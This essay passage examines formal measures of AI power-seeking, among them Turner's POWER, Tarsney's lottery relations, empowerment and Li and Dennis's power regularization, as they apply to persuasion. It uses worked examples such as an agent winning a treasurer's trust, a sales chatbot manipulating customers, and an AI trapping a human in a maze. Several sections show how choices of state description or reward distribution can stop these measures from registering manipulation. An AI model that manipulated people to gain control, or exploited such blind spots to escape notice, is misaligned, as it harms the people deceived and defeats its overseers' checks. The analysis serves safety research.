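Few opinions are permanent, so suppose instead that the agent can move the resident from any of the three states to any other in a single step, as often as it likes. It can then choose among all three states at every step, and its POWER is 3/4 in each of them. The agent that wants b1 still converts her at once, but this doesn't change its POWER. If the agent can switch her between b1 and b0 but can never make her undecided again, converting her lowers its POWER from 3/4 to 2/3.

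Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, persuading the resident could raise or lower the agent's POWER by at most 0.01.

The agent lost POWER in the resident's case because the change in her belief was permanent. This makes POWER a poor guide to how badly an agent is treating someone. An agent that shows the resident sound evidence of the mayor's honesty may change her mind for good, which lowers its POWER, but an agent that can switch her opinion on and off keeps its POWER at the maximum throughout. That maximum reflects the agent's hold on her, but it doesn't change when the agent uses that hold.

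### Persuading a whole town

Now suppose there are ten residents, all undecided, and the agent can permanently convert one per step, in either direction, or stop at any point. Each resident can end up undecided, convinced that the mayor is honest, or convinced that the mayor is dishonest, which makes 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible patterns of opinion. Each conversion divides the number of patterns the agent can still reach by three. As γ approaches 1, the agent's POWER approaches the following values.

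| Residents still undecided | Patterns within reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.99998 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Persuading the first eight residents lowers the agent's POWER by less than 0.1, and persuading the last two lowers it by a further 0.4. Persuading half the town lowers it by less than half a percentage point. These figures depend on giving every pattern of opinion its own independent reward, as though someone might care deeply which five residents were convinced. POWER still falls, as it does with one resident, but the size of the fall is a very poor measure of how many people the agent has persuaded.

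Persuading one person often makes it possible to persuade another. Suppose there are two residents. The second will listen to the agent only if the first has vouched for it, and the first will vouch for it only if she thinks the mayor is honest. At the start the agent can reach five patterns, and POWER approaches 5/6. If the agent convinces the first resident that the mayor is honest, three remain and POWER is 3/4. If it convinces her that the mayor is dishonest, only one remains and POWER is 1/2. Convincing her that the mayor is honest therefore leaves the agent with more POWER than convincing her of the opposite, but less than doing nothing. Whether it counts as power-seeking depends on which alternative the tester compares it with.

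Doing nothing scores higher than recruiting the first resident because, in a model without chance, the agent could already reach everything that it can reach after recruiting her. If the model includes chance, and the agent isn't sure that she will agree, its POWER can jump when she does.

### Knowing what to say

V* is the value an agent would get if it found the best possible plan. Turner and colleagues concede that this can give strange results. For example, some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. The problem is worse for persuasion, because the actions are messages and the number of possible messages is enormous. Perhaps some page of text would make the treasurer trust a stranger. If so, POWER counts the benefit of that text for every agent that can send her a page, even agents that would never think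 of writing it.

Their appendix offers a version of POWER that uses the plan the agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best plan. In state T, an agent that has the treasurer's trust but acts at random gets an average of 1/2, no more than if she were sceptical. If it knows how to ask for the money but not for the computers, it can choose between A and B, and its power is 2/3. Once it learns how to ask for both, its power is the full 3/4. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning what persuades people, before it has persuaded anyone.

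This version makes more sense for belief influence, because two chatbots with the same access to the same person can differ greatly in what they could get her to believe, and the original formula would give them the same POWER. Its drawback is that someone has to find out what the agent would do with each of many goals, most of which it doesn't have.

### Goals that ignore people's minds

So far, every state has had its own reward, including states that differ only in what somebody thinks. One could object that few real goals are about what people think, and choose a reward distribution under which reward doesn't depend on mental states.

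The treasurer's case gives the same result after this change. If the rewards of T and N are set to zero and those of A, B and C stay random, POWER is still 3/4 with her trust and 1/2 without it. Winning her trust is strictly better for two-thirds of reward functions and makes no difference for the rest. Her trust is valuable because of the money and the computers, even to an agent that doesn't value trust for its own sake.

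The resident's example no longer shows power-seeking if the reward distribution ignores opinions. Her three states differ only in her opinion of the mayor, so such a distribution must give all three the same reward. The agent then receives the same randomly drawn reward whatever it does. Its POWER is 1/2 while it waits and 1/2 after either conversion, so no action seeks strictly more POWER than any other, even one that settles her opinion for life.

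Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution and that designers are more likely to specify some arrangements of rewards than others. A designer might reward an agent for changing opinions, as the persuasion score described earlier does. The theorem about "most" goals does not settle which distribution to use. It counts all rearrangements of the rewards, and rearranging rewards freely among states produces goals that favour one opinion over another, even if the original distribution had none. Anyone who rules out such goals as unrealistic is therefore excluding some of the cases the theorem counts.

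Some goals about minds also fall outside the usual set-up. Tarsney points out that the theorems assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, and in Turner and colleagues' model those rewards depend on the state. An agent might want the resident to reach her opinion by her own reasoning. The model can represent this goal only if the state records how she formed her opinion as well as what it is.

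## How the description of states can hide persuasion

A state can represent how a resident formed her opinion only if it records some of what the agent said to her. But if states record enough of the past, POWER can be equal for every action the agent could take, including persuasion. Alexander Turner and a commenter called Ofer argued about this at length, mostly using the example of a sales chatbot.

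The argument began in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a thread about Carlsmith's report where Turner posts as TurnTrout. Ofer objected that people do not become less powerful, in the ordinary sense, right after paying college tuition, even though they can no longer choose whether to pay it. Ofer added that in a sufficiently complicated world, every state an agent could reach at a given step would have the same POWER. Turner replied in a separate post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. The chatbot came up in the comments on that post.

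### The endless conversation

In Ofer's example, the state is everything that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. Ofer asked whether the state includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer closes her browser window. If it does, the chatbot can always send another message, and nothing it writes affects how many messages it can choose from next.

Suppose it has only two messages, an honest description of the product (h) and a manipulative one (m). If the customer's replies depend only on the conversation so far, we can leave them out of the diagram. Two steps then look like this:

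```
start
├── h
│   ├── hh
│   └── hm
└── m
    ├── mh
    └── mm
```

As in the earlier examples, each state gets its own independent random reward. If the conversation freezes after two messages, the chatbot can choose between two permanent states from h and between two others from m, so its POWER is 2/3 in both h and m. Its POWER is 1/2 in each of the four permanent states, so it falls by the same amount whatever the chatbot writes. If the conversation never ends, POWER stays constant, because the tree below every state has the same shape. In both versions, manipulating the customer seeks no more POWER than being honest with her.

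Turner pointed out that an endless tree has infinitely many states, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover. Ofer replied that a finite tree is enough if the agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches.

The result does depend on how predictable the customer is. If she answers the chatbot's second message in one of two equally likely ways, the chatbot can choose its message but not her answer, and its POWER before sending that message is about 0.62 instead of 0.67. A first message that made her more predictable would therefore increase its POWER. But a customer who is certain to refuse is just as predictable as one who is certain to buy, so we can infer little from this about whether she trusts the chatbot.

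Ofer thought equal POWER was the wrong answer for a very capable chatbot, which might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Ofer imagined a message that "hacks" the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the computers on the internet to increase what she pays. The chatbot's POWER after sending that message would still be the same as after sending an honest description of the product.

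### Turner's defence

Turner agrees that POWER is constant here and thinks it should be, because nothing that happens to the customer or the rest of the world changes what the chatbot can write. He says that an agent in this position "can't gain or lose power, just freely steer through different trajectories". There is therefore no particular message that most goals favour. For every reward function that makes m the better opening, swapping the rewards on the two branches gives one that makes h the better opening.

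Turner supports this by comparing the chatbot with an agent that writes one string of text into a first slot, another into a second slot, and so on, with no customer. The two models have exactly the same tree, so relabelling the states turns one into the other. Relabelling can't change what most reward functions favour. If most goals favoured taking over the world in the chatbot's model, most goals would also favour some particular pattern of strings in the slot model, which he finds absurd.

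The argument works if all rearrangements of the rewards count equally. But relabelling can turn an ordinary goal into a bizarre one. For example, a sales chatbot's goal of getting the customer to pay becomes, in the slot model, the goal of producing one of a long list of strings with nothing obvious in common. Nobody would think of giving an agent that goal. So someone who expects agents to have ordinary goals can accept the equivalence and still expect the chatbot to manipulate people.

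Turner also says that POWER will change as it should once the model includes shutdown, interference or resources. To check this in the small tree, suppose the customer leaves after an honest message, which ends the conversation, but stays for one more message after a manipulative one. POWER is then 1/2 at h and 2/3 at m, so manipulation seeks more POWER. If instead the company shuts the chatbot down for manipulating people, POWER is 2/3 at h and 1/2 at m, so honesty seeks more POWER. Ofer had already accepted that POWER generally works in problems where an agent can lose its ability to influence its surroundings. In this example, though, the customer's beliefs matter only because they affect whether the chatbot can keep writing.

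### One goal and most goals

Some of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding about the state. Ofer first described it as the text of the conversation, but later apologised and explained that it was meant to record the position of every atom in an Earth-like world. The two were also considering different goals. Ofer was considering a single reward function, the amount that the customer pays, and argued that the best plan for it might involve seizing control of a great deal. Turner replied that a strategy is instrumentally convergent only if most reward functions favour it. Ofer answered that claims about most reward functions would matter if an AI's goal were drawn at random from all possible ones, but that this didn't seem a relevant case.

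The small tree can support either of them. Suppose the customer buys only if the chatbot first manipulates her and then describes the product honestly, which is the state mh. Suppose also that we count only goals that depend solely on whether she buys, so every state without a sale has the same reward. The chatbot's POWER is then 1/2 at h, where it can't make a sale, and 2/3 at m, where it can choose whether to make one. Manipulation is strictly better for half of these goals and no worse for the others. The messages and the customer are the same as before, and only the reward distribution has changed.

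Ofer suggested weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, with more weight on goals that have short descriptions. Turner had no objection in principle, since the formula for POWER works with such a distribution. But he doubted it would do what Ofer wanted, because some goals about an agent's exact history also have short descriptions. He did expect the goals people give agents to be structured enough for instrumental convergence to appear in practice.

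By this point Turner and Ofer agree about the mathematics. Turner has shown that the chatbot's tree gives no reason to expect manipulation from an agent if we know nothing about its goal. But we do know something about a sales chatbot's goal, so, as Ofer has shown, we can't conclude from equal POWER that it has no reason to manipulate people. Ofer's point seems more important for judging a real chatbot.

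### A record that changes nothing

Ofer also made a more general argument that doesn't need a chatbot. It adds an "action logger" to any model, which records everything the agent does and has no other effect. Every sequence of actions then leads to its own state, so if the agent always has the same number of actions, POWER is equal for all the states it could reach at a given step.

In the treasurer's case, the agent's POWER was 3/4 if it had won her trust (state T) and 1/2 if it had left her sceptical (state N). Suppose that in either state it can ask her for money, ask her for computers or ask for nothing. If she is sceptical, she refuses both requests, so all three actions lead to the same outcome, in which the company carries on as before. If the description of the state also includes a log of which action the agent took, that one outcome becomes three states with three independent rewards.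 POWER at N then rises to 3/4, the same as at T, although the treasurer still refuses both requests.

Ofer thought it made no sense that adding a harmless log to the state could stop instrumental convergence from applying. Turner replied that instrumental convergence does stop applying to goals about states that include the log, because those goals can reward any behaviour. For example, a reward function could give 1 if the log begins with a particular list of actions and 0 otherwise. Adding the log changes nothing if we keep the original goals, which ignore it.

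If goals that treat every logged state separately have total probability q, and goals that ignore the log have the rest, the difference between T and N is (1 − q)/4. When q is 10 percent, the difference is 0.225, compared with 0.25 when q is zero. It disappears only if every goal depends on the log.

Turner thought that examples like this, including Ofer's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, relied on "really weird modelling choices". He also objected that the logger keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has destroyed the agent. An ordinary security camera would not, since a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera films. Ofer replied that a complicated world contains such records even without a logger. If a state gives the position of every atom, different actions will usually leave different traces, and if the laws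 of physics are deterministic and reversible, the present state contains enough information to work out the past.

Ofer's reply is especially relevant to persuasion, because people remember what others say to them. The sceptical treasurer will remember whether the agent asked her for money or for computers. If a modeller included her beliefs in the state to capture the agent's influence, and also recorded her memories in detail, the state would accidentally contain a log of the agent's actions. Under independent rewards, her trust would again make no difference to the agent's POWER.

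### Who chooses the states?

In his post, Turner argues that modellers aren't free to divide up the world as they like. An agent's designers decide what it observes and which actions it can take, and these decisions, together with how the environment works, determine the model. His example is the video game Pac-Man, in which most reward functions favour staying alive because death leads to a single "game over" state. We can confirm that there is only one such state by looking at how the agent receives the game. *MDPs are not subjective*, a copy of the post on Turner's own website, says it is "both falsifiable and false" that this state is really five googolplex different states, which would make dying the choice with the most options.

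A commenter named Adam replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Pac-Man's designers could have given it just three states, one for the start, one for meeting the ghost and one for living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then not be power-seeking. Turner answered that there doesn't have to be one correct design. To predict how agents will behave, he would consider the designs people might use and, for each one, decide which goals are likely and apply the theory.

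This answer works well for Pac-Man but helps less with persuasion. A chatbot observes text but not the customer's beliefs, so Turner's rule leads back to a model made of text, plus whatever ends the conversation. To find out how the chatbot affects those beliefs, a tester needs a model that includes something the chatbot can't observe.

Treating every text as a separate state also causes trouble in practice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to measure how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a method that counts strings treats them as two. Song and colleagues therefore used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with the same meaning get similar lists. They tested this on two simple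 puzzles, moving around a grid and moving disks between rods. When they paraphrased the descriptions, their estimates stayed close to the true values, while counting strings produced much larger errors.

Grouping texts by meaning would remove many of the pointless distinctions in the chatbot's tree. But Song and colleagues could check their answers because each text describes a definite puzzle position, whereas a tester can't check what a customer is thinking. The treasurer's "I'll look into it" means much the same whether she trusts the agent or is politely getting rid of it, so a method that groups her replies by meaning could treat the two situations as one.

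### Leaving the treasurer's trust out

A modeller can also combine T and N deliberately, by recording the money and the computers but not whether the treasurer trusts the agent. If the modeller assumes that she grants half of all requests, the agent's POWER in the combined state is 0.625, halfway between the original 3/4 and 1/2. The agent reaches this state whether or not it tries to win her trust, so winning her trust no longer counts as seeking more POWER than leaving her sceptical.

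A tester can catch this mistake. In an MDP, what happens next may depend only on the present state and the agent's action, a requirement called the Markov condition. The treasurer's answer also depends on whether the agent won her trust earlier, so the combined model breaks the condition. If the agent's earlier messages help to predict her answers even given the present state and action, the state is missing relevant information.

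The same check may find nothing wrong with a model of the agent that writes to the town. Suppose a resident's opinion of the mayor affects nothing else in the model, because she doesn't vote, spend money or talk to her neighbours about it. A modeller can then drop her opinion and still predict everything that remains. The Markov condition holds, but the model leaves out the campaign's only effect and can't express the agent's goal, since no state includes her opinion. Turner told Ofer that the choice of states determines which reward functions we can express. A tester will find this kind of goal only by deciding in advance to record what people believe.

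### Recording the treasurer's mood

Too much detail causes a milder problem. Suppose the modeller records the treasurer's mood along with each permanent outcome, and the agent can put her in any of three moods whether or not she trusts it. With her trust, it can reach three outcomes in three moods each, or nine states, and its POWER is 9/10. Without her trust, it can reach one outcome in three moods, and its POWER is 3/4. The difference between T and N has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.15, although her trust still gets the agent the same money and computers. It shrinks further as the modeller adds more moods:

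| Moods recorded | POWER with her trust | POWER without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.909 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.007 |

POWER rises in both columns because the agent can control the treasurer's mood and any mood might matter to an agent under these reward functions. If her mood varied at random among three equally likely moods, POWER would be about 0.64 with her trust and 1/2 without it. In every case, winning her trust seeks more POWER than leaving her sceptical, because her trust adds to the agent's options and removes none. The order of the two actions is therefore more reliable than the size of the difference in POWER between them.

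Uneven detail can even reverse which state has more POWER. Suppose the modeller ignores moods but records why a sceptical treasurer turned the agent away, and the agent can bring about any of four reasons. It can now reach four permanent states without her trust and only three with it, so its POWER is 4/5 at N and 3/4 at T, and leaving her sceptical becomes the power-seeking choice. This is a small version of Dreamland, the large network of harmless states that Thorstad uses against arguments that count options. He has some sympathy with the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that such states are much alike and value them similarly, but says that it gives up the counting on which the original argument depended. In the treasurer example, the reply means giving all four refusals the same reward as the outcome in which the company carries on as before, which brings POWER at N back to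 1/2.

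## Power as the range of outcomes an agent can reach

POWER assigns a number to each state, but calculating it requires a probability distribution over reward functions. Tarsney avoids this requirement by comparing the outcomes an agent could bring about from different positions. Other researchers measure the effects an agent can observe, the best result it could get against other players, or the damage it could do to them. Persuasion can count as power under all of these definitions, but not always in the same cases.

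### More lotteries, more power

In Tarsney's framework, an agent goes through a finite series of choices and chance events to reach one of several final outcomes. Each plan it could follow assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

He gives four precise definitions of "wider" and, for each, works out how a "random agent" would choose between two positions. A random agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, leaves every set of preferences possible, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

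| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Would a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | A set that surrounds the other's lotteries, so the agent could improve on each of them in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
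| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not |

Tarsney calls convergence absolute when a choice has probability 1, strict when it is more likely than not, and weak when it is at least as likely as not.

The treasurer's trust counts as power by inclusion because it adds to the lotteries over outcomes that the agent can choose from and removes none. Without her trust, the company is certain to carry on as before. With it, the agent can also get money or computers, or choose among the three outcomes at random. A random agent that ranks the three outcomes without ties chooses to win her trust with probability 5/6, which matches the share of reward functions for which winning it was optimal for a very farsighted agent.

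The treasurer's trust doesn't satisfy interiority here, because the company is certain to carry on as before without it, and an agent that wants that outcome can't do better. But suppose that a sceptical treasurer would make up her own mind, with a 50 percent chance of changing nothing and a 25 percent chance each of moving the money or renting the computers. Any agent that cared about the outcome could then use her trust to improve on this lottery, so it would prefer to have her trust.

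Such an agent would also take risks to gain her trust. If it wants only the money, it has a 25 percent chance of getting it without her trust and can guarantee getting it with her trust. It should therefore try to win her over as long as the chance of being shut down for trying is below 75 percent.

Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's complaint that results like these can be too easy, since an ability gained without giving anything up is never bad to have. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks for power, and that they cover some familiar subgoals, such as survival and getting information when doing so requires no sacrifice. It is less certain that they cover trust, because an agent may have to give up other options to win it.

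### When one group's trust costs another's

Suppose a town has three candidates for mayor. An agent can win the trust of either the council or the local newspaper, but not both, because the two dislike each other. If the council trusts the agent, it can have one candidate removed from the ballot, leaving the other two with a 50 percent chance each. If the newspaper trusts the agent, it can have one candidate endorsed, who then has a 60 percent chance of winning, while the others have 20 percent each.

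None of Tarsney's four relations ranks these two positions. Only the council can reduce a candidate's chances to zero, only the newspaper can raise them above one-half, and relabelling the candidates changes neither fact. An agent that would be happy with any candidate but one does better with the council, which can rule that candidate out, while the newspaper can only reduce the candidate's chances to 20 percent. If the agent wants one particular candidate to win, it does better with the newspaper, which can give that candidate a 60 percent chance, compared with 50 percent from the council.

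These numbers come from Tarsney's proof that the gap is unavoidable. Without knowing more about agents' goals, nobody can rank every pair of positions by power so that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. POWER gets its complete ranking by assuming a reward distribution, and a different distribution can change the order. If each candidate's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the council scores 0.625 and the newspaper 0.6. If exactly one candidate is worth 1 and the others nothing, the newspaper still scores 0.6 but the council drops to 0.5.

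Relabelling also has a weakness, because it can count an option as offering more power even when a random agent is no more likely to choose it. Suppose that befriending the incumbent's supporters gives the incumbent a 1/2 chance of winning, the challenger 1/3 and an outsider 1/6. Befriending the challenger's supporters lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One swaps the incumbent's and challenger's chances, and the other gives the challenger 2/3 and the incumbent and outsider 1/6 each. The challenger's supporters offer more power by permuted inclusion, but an agent will befriend them only if it prefers the challenger to the incumbent, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is why Tarsney can prove only weak convergence for that relation.

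When an agent must choose whose trust to win, the theory therefore often predicts nothing. Tarsney argues that it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If the agent could win over the council, the newspaper and everyone else who mattered, it could pick the mayor. No agent would do better with only the council's trust, and every agent that cared who won would do worse with only the newspaper's. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive as absolute power. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

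Absolute power in this sense can depend entirely on other people's attitudes. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would defer to any suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, even though nobody has changed anyone's mind, and one friend's power doesn't reduce the others'. When people want different things and won't defer, he expects power to be at least partly competitive.

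### What the agent can observe

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, doesn't refer to goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the later observation. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. In effect, the agent is sending messages to its future self through the world, and empowerment is the most information it could send this way.

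In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about. If the agent can send the treasurer any of three messages, and she answers one with a yes, one with a no and one with a question, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If two of the messages get the same reply, it drops to 1 bit. Unreliable reactions reduce it further. If there are two messages and two possible replies, and each message gets the wrong reply 10 percent of the time, the agent's empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

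The measure does not favour physical things. Salge and colleagues mention that Klyubin and his co-authors' examples included a chimpanzee's social status, money in a bank account and the sugar around a bacterium. But *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) explains that an agent's influence adds to its empowerment only to the extent that the agent can observe it.

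An agent that convinces a whole town that the mayor is honest has an empowerment of zero if it never hears back from anybody. Its score would be the same if every message had gone to a spam folder. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, which is an odd way to describe an agent that has changed the town's beliefs.

If the agent sees an opinion poll that reports only whether most residents think the mayor is honest, its empowerment can't exceed 1 bit, even in a town of a million. If the poll instead reports the individual views of ten residents, and the agent has time to convince each one that the mayor is honest, convince them that the mayor is dishonest, or leave them undecided, its empowerment is almost 16 bits. The agent has the same influence over the residents in both cases.

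A tester could try to fix this by measuring the agent's effect on the world instead of on its own sensors. Song and colleagues define their version over the underlying state for this reason, so a change of mind that the agent doesn't observe would count if the state included it. But they still have to estimate the measure from text, and they use the actions an agent tends to take instead of the mix that would maximize the score. An agent that always sends the same article praising the mayor therefore scores zero, even if the article convinces everyone, because an action that never varies can't carry information about what follows. The measure is thus poor at detecting agents that persuade by repeating one action, though Song and colleagues found that it tracks average task performance well.

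Someone also has to choose which parts of the future state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects them. If the sensor leaves out the residents' opinions, persuading the residents adds nothing to the agent's measured power.

Empowerment can be high but useless if it counts outcomes that have nothing to do with the agent's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and a robot that can set up her surroundings in one of two ways. In one, she can flip any of seven switches unrelated to her goals. In the other, the switches don't work, but she can achieve whichever goal she has. Over three steps, her empowerment is 9 bits with the working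 switches and about 3.7 bits with the setup that lets her achieve her goal.

Empowerment could also rank persuaders by how many different responses they can produce, regardless of how much those responses matter. An agent that can steer a treasurer's small talk in 512 distinguishable ways has 9 bits of empowerment, even if she would never lend it any money, while an agent that can get her to do any of three important things, and nothing else, has about 1.58 bits.

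Empowerment also doesn't distinguish trust from reliable hostility. A treasurer who always does the opposite of what the agent asks gives the agent as much empowerment as one who always complies, since each request still has its own visible result. This seems right for a measure of influence, because an agent that knows her habit can ask for the opposite of what it wants. But it means that high empowerment isn't evidence that anybody believes the agent.

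We also can't tell from one party's empowerment what happens to anyone else. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that AI assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's.

### Power among several players

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games in which several players act at once. In Stavrianos's account, a player's power is the best expected reward she could get while everyone else sticks to their present strategies, averaged over the goals she might have:

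POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

In this formula, t is player i's goal, a is her action, and σ₋ᵢ is the list of the other players' strategies. The function f gives her expected reward, and the maximum is over her actions.

Suppose an agent and a teammate can each work on a report or a film, and a project gets finished only if both work on it. The agent is equally likely to want either project, and it gets a reward of 1 if the one it wants gets finished. The teammate knows which project the agent wants. The agent's power depends on the teammate's strategy.

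| Teammate's strategy | Reward if the agent wants the report | Reward if it wants the film | Agent's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the report | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always the film | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whichever the agent wants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, she always works on the report. If the agent persuades her to follow its wishes, its power doubles. If it wants the film and instead persuades her that films are always better, its reward rises from 0 to 1 but its power stays at 1/2. Making her responsive to its wishes raises the agent's power, but an agent with only one goal may not need that.

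The definition takes the teammate's strategy as given, so it doesn't model the act of persuading her. We can only compare the agent's power before and after she changes her strategy. Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games that unfold over time, where persuading her could be one of the agent's moves.

He and Turner also prove a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' powers add up to at least that total, and they equal it only if everyone is already responding as well as possible to everyone else. For example, if a win at chess is worth 1 and a loss 0, the rewards add up to 1. But two beginners may each play badly enough that the other could win by responding as well as possible. Each then has a power of 1, so their powers add up to 2. As the players improve, they give each other fewer chances to win, and their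 total power falls toward 1.

Even in a constant-sum game, a persuader can gain power without anyone else losing it. Suppose an agent talks its chess opponent into a terrible opening. The agent's power goes up because it can now win easily. The opponent's power doesn't change, since it depends on the best reply she could make to the agent's strategy, not on the reply she actually makes. On this definition, misleading a person isn't enough to disempower her. The theorem also doesn't cover most persuasion, which takes place between people whose interests partly agree.

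### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) took a different approach in computer experiments posted to the AI Alignment Forum. They put a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells. The human first learned the best way to move for each of many reward functions, with no AI optimising around it. Harris and Suo then kept the human's learned behaviour fixed while the AI learned the best way to move in response, for each of many reward functions of its own. For every pair of positions in the maze, they calculated how well each agent would do on average.

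The two agents' rewards were unrelated, so neither was rewarded for harming the other. But the positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. Harris and Suo measured this as a correlation, where −1 would mean the agents' interests in position were perfectly opposed and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
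|---|---|---|
| Short (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Stopping the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an advantage that appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

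The experiments are good evidence that agents with unrelated goals can end up competing for position, at least in small mazes, but they aren't evidence about persuasion, because the human in the maze has no beliefs about the AI and the AI can't say anything. The human's behaviour is also fixed before the AI arrives, so the AI can exploit it but not change it.

Harris and Suo's measure of the human's POWER would nevertheless suit persuasion better than Stavrianos's, because it is based on what the human would actually do rather than the best the human could do. If a modeller let the human's behaviour depend on the AI's messages, misleading the human could lower the human's POWER, as it should for the chess player with the terrible opening.

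### Power over someone's reward

All these measures describe what an agent can bring about for itself, even when other people are involved. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) instead measures one agent's power over another. This power is the amount by which the second agent's expected total reward would fall if the first turned against it for a single step and then went back to normal.

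Li and Dennis illustrate the idea with a game in which you earn 3 by playing X or 2 by playing Y. If the other player attacks, X earns you nothing but Y still earns 2. The other player therefore has a power of 3 over you if you play X and none if you play Y. We can read X as taking an adviser's word for something and Y as giving up some reward to check it. Li and Dennis train agents on their reward minus a penalty, which is a weight λ times the power that others have over them. Taking the adviser's word is then worth 3 − 3λ and checking is still worth 2, so checking is better whenever λ is more than 1/3.

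One experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup. They can make nine soups if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other can then spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If each keeps to a private pot, they can make only eight. In one set of runs, with λ at 0.25, the penalty led the cooks to give up some soup so as to depend less on each other. The average reward fell from about 105 to 94, and the power over one of the cooks fell from about 217 to 86.

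On this measure, the treasurer's trust gives the agent power over her if a false invoice would make her worse off. The agent that writes to the town has no power over a resident who loses nothing by being wrong about the mayor, even if it can make her believe whatever it likes. That ability would count as power under Tarsney's definitions if the outcomes included her opinion, and under empowerment if the agent could see her opinion change.

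Li and Dennis also point out that one player can affect another's reward without having any power over it. If everything a co-player could do would reduce your reward by 10, the loss is unavoidable and the co-player has no power over you. This is awkward for deception, because the measure starts from what the co-player is expected to do. An adviser that already tells the treasurer the most damaging lies it can has no power over her, since it couldn't make things worse by turning against her. An honest adviser she trusts completely has a great deal of power, because it could start lying to her.

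The measure is therefore better at showing who could be betrayed than who is being deceived. It also considers only one step of betrayal, and Li and Dennis leave longer betrayals to future work. By this measure, a newsletter that misleads its readers slightly every week might have almost no power over them in any single issue, however much they eventually lose by believing it.

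## A model in which reliance on advice is the source of power

Oberman models a relationship in which influence builds over many exchanges, as when a newsletter misleads its readers a little every week. His AI adviser can only send messages, so it affects the world only when a person acts on them. She can ignore any message, but over time she may follow more of the advice, and the adviser's own messages can cause this. Her reliance is the fraction of her behaviour that currently follows the messages, and in this model it is the source of all the adviser's power.

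Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and couldn't work out the route on her own. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

### How reliance works and grows

Write ε (epsilon) for reliance, a number between 0 and 1. In each round, what happens next is a mixture:

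next state = own behaviour with probability 1 − ε, advised behaviour with probability ε

Suppose the treasurer handles one invoice a day and, without advice, would check each one before paying. An adviser tells her every day to pay without checking. If her reliance is 0.3, she follows this advice on 30 percent of days and checks the invoice on the other 70 percent.

Reliance is different from agreement, since a treasurer who ignores the adviser will still do what it recommends whenever that matches her own plan. To measure reliance, we have to look at cases where the recommendation and her plan differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. If 20 of the adviser's last 100 recommendations went against the treasurer's judgment and she followed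 5 of them, her reliance is 0.25.

After each message, reliance changes by this rule:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

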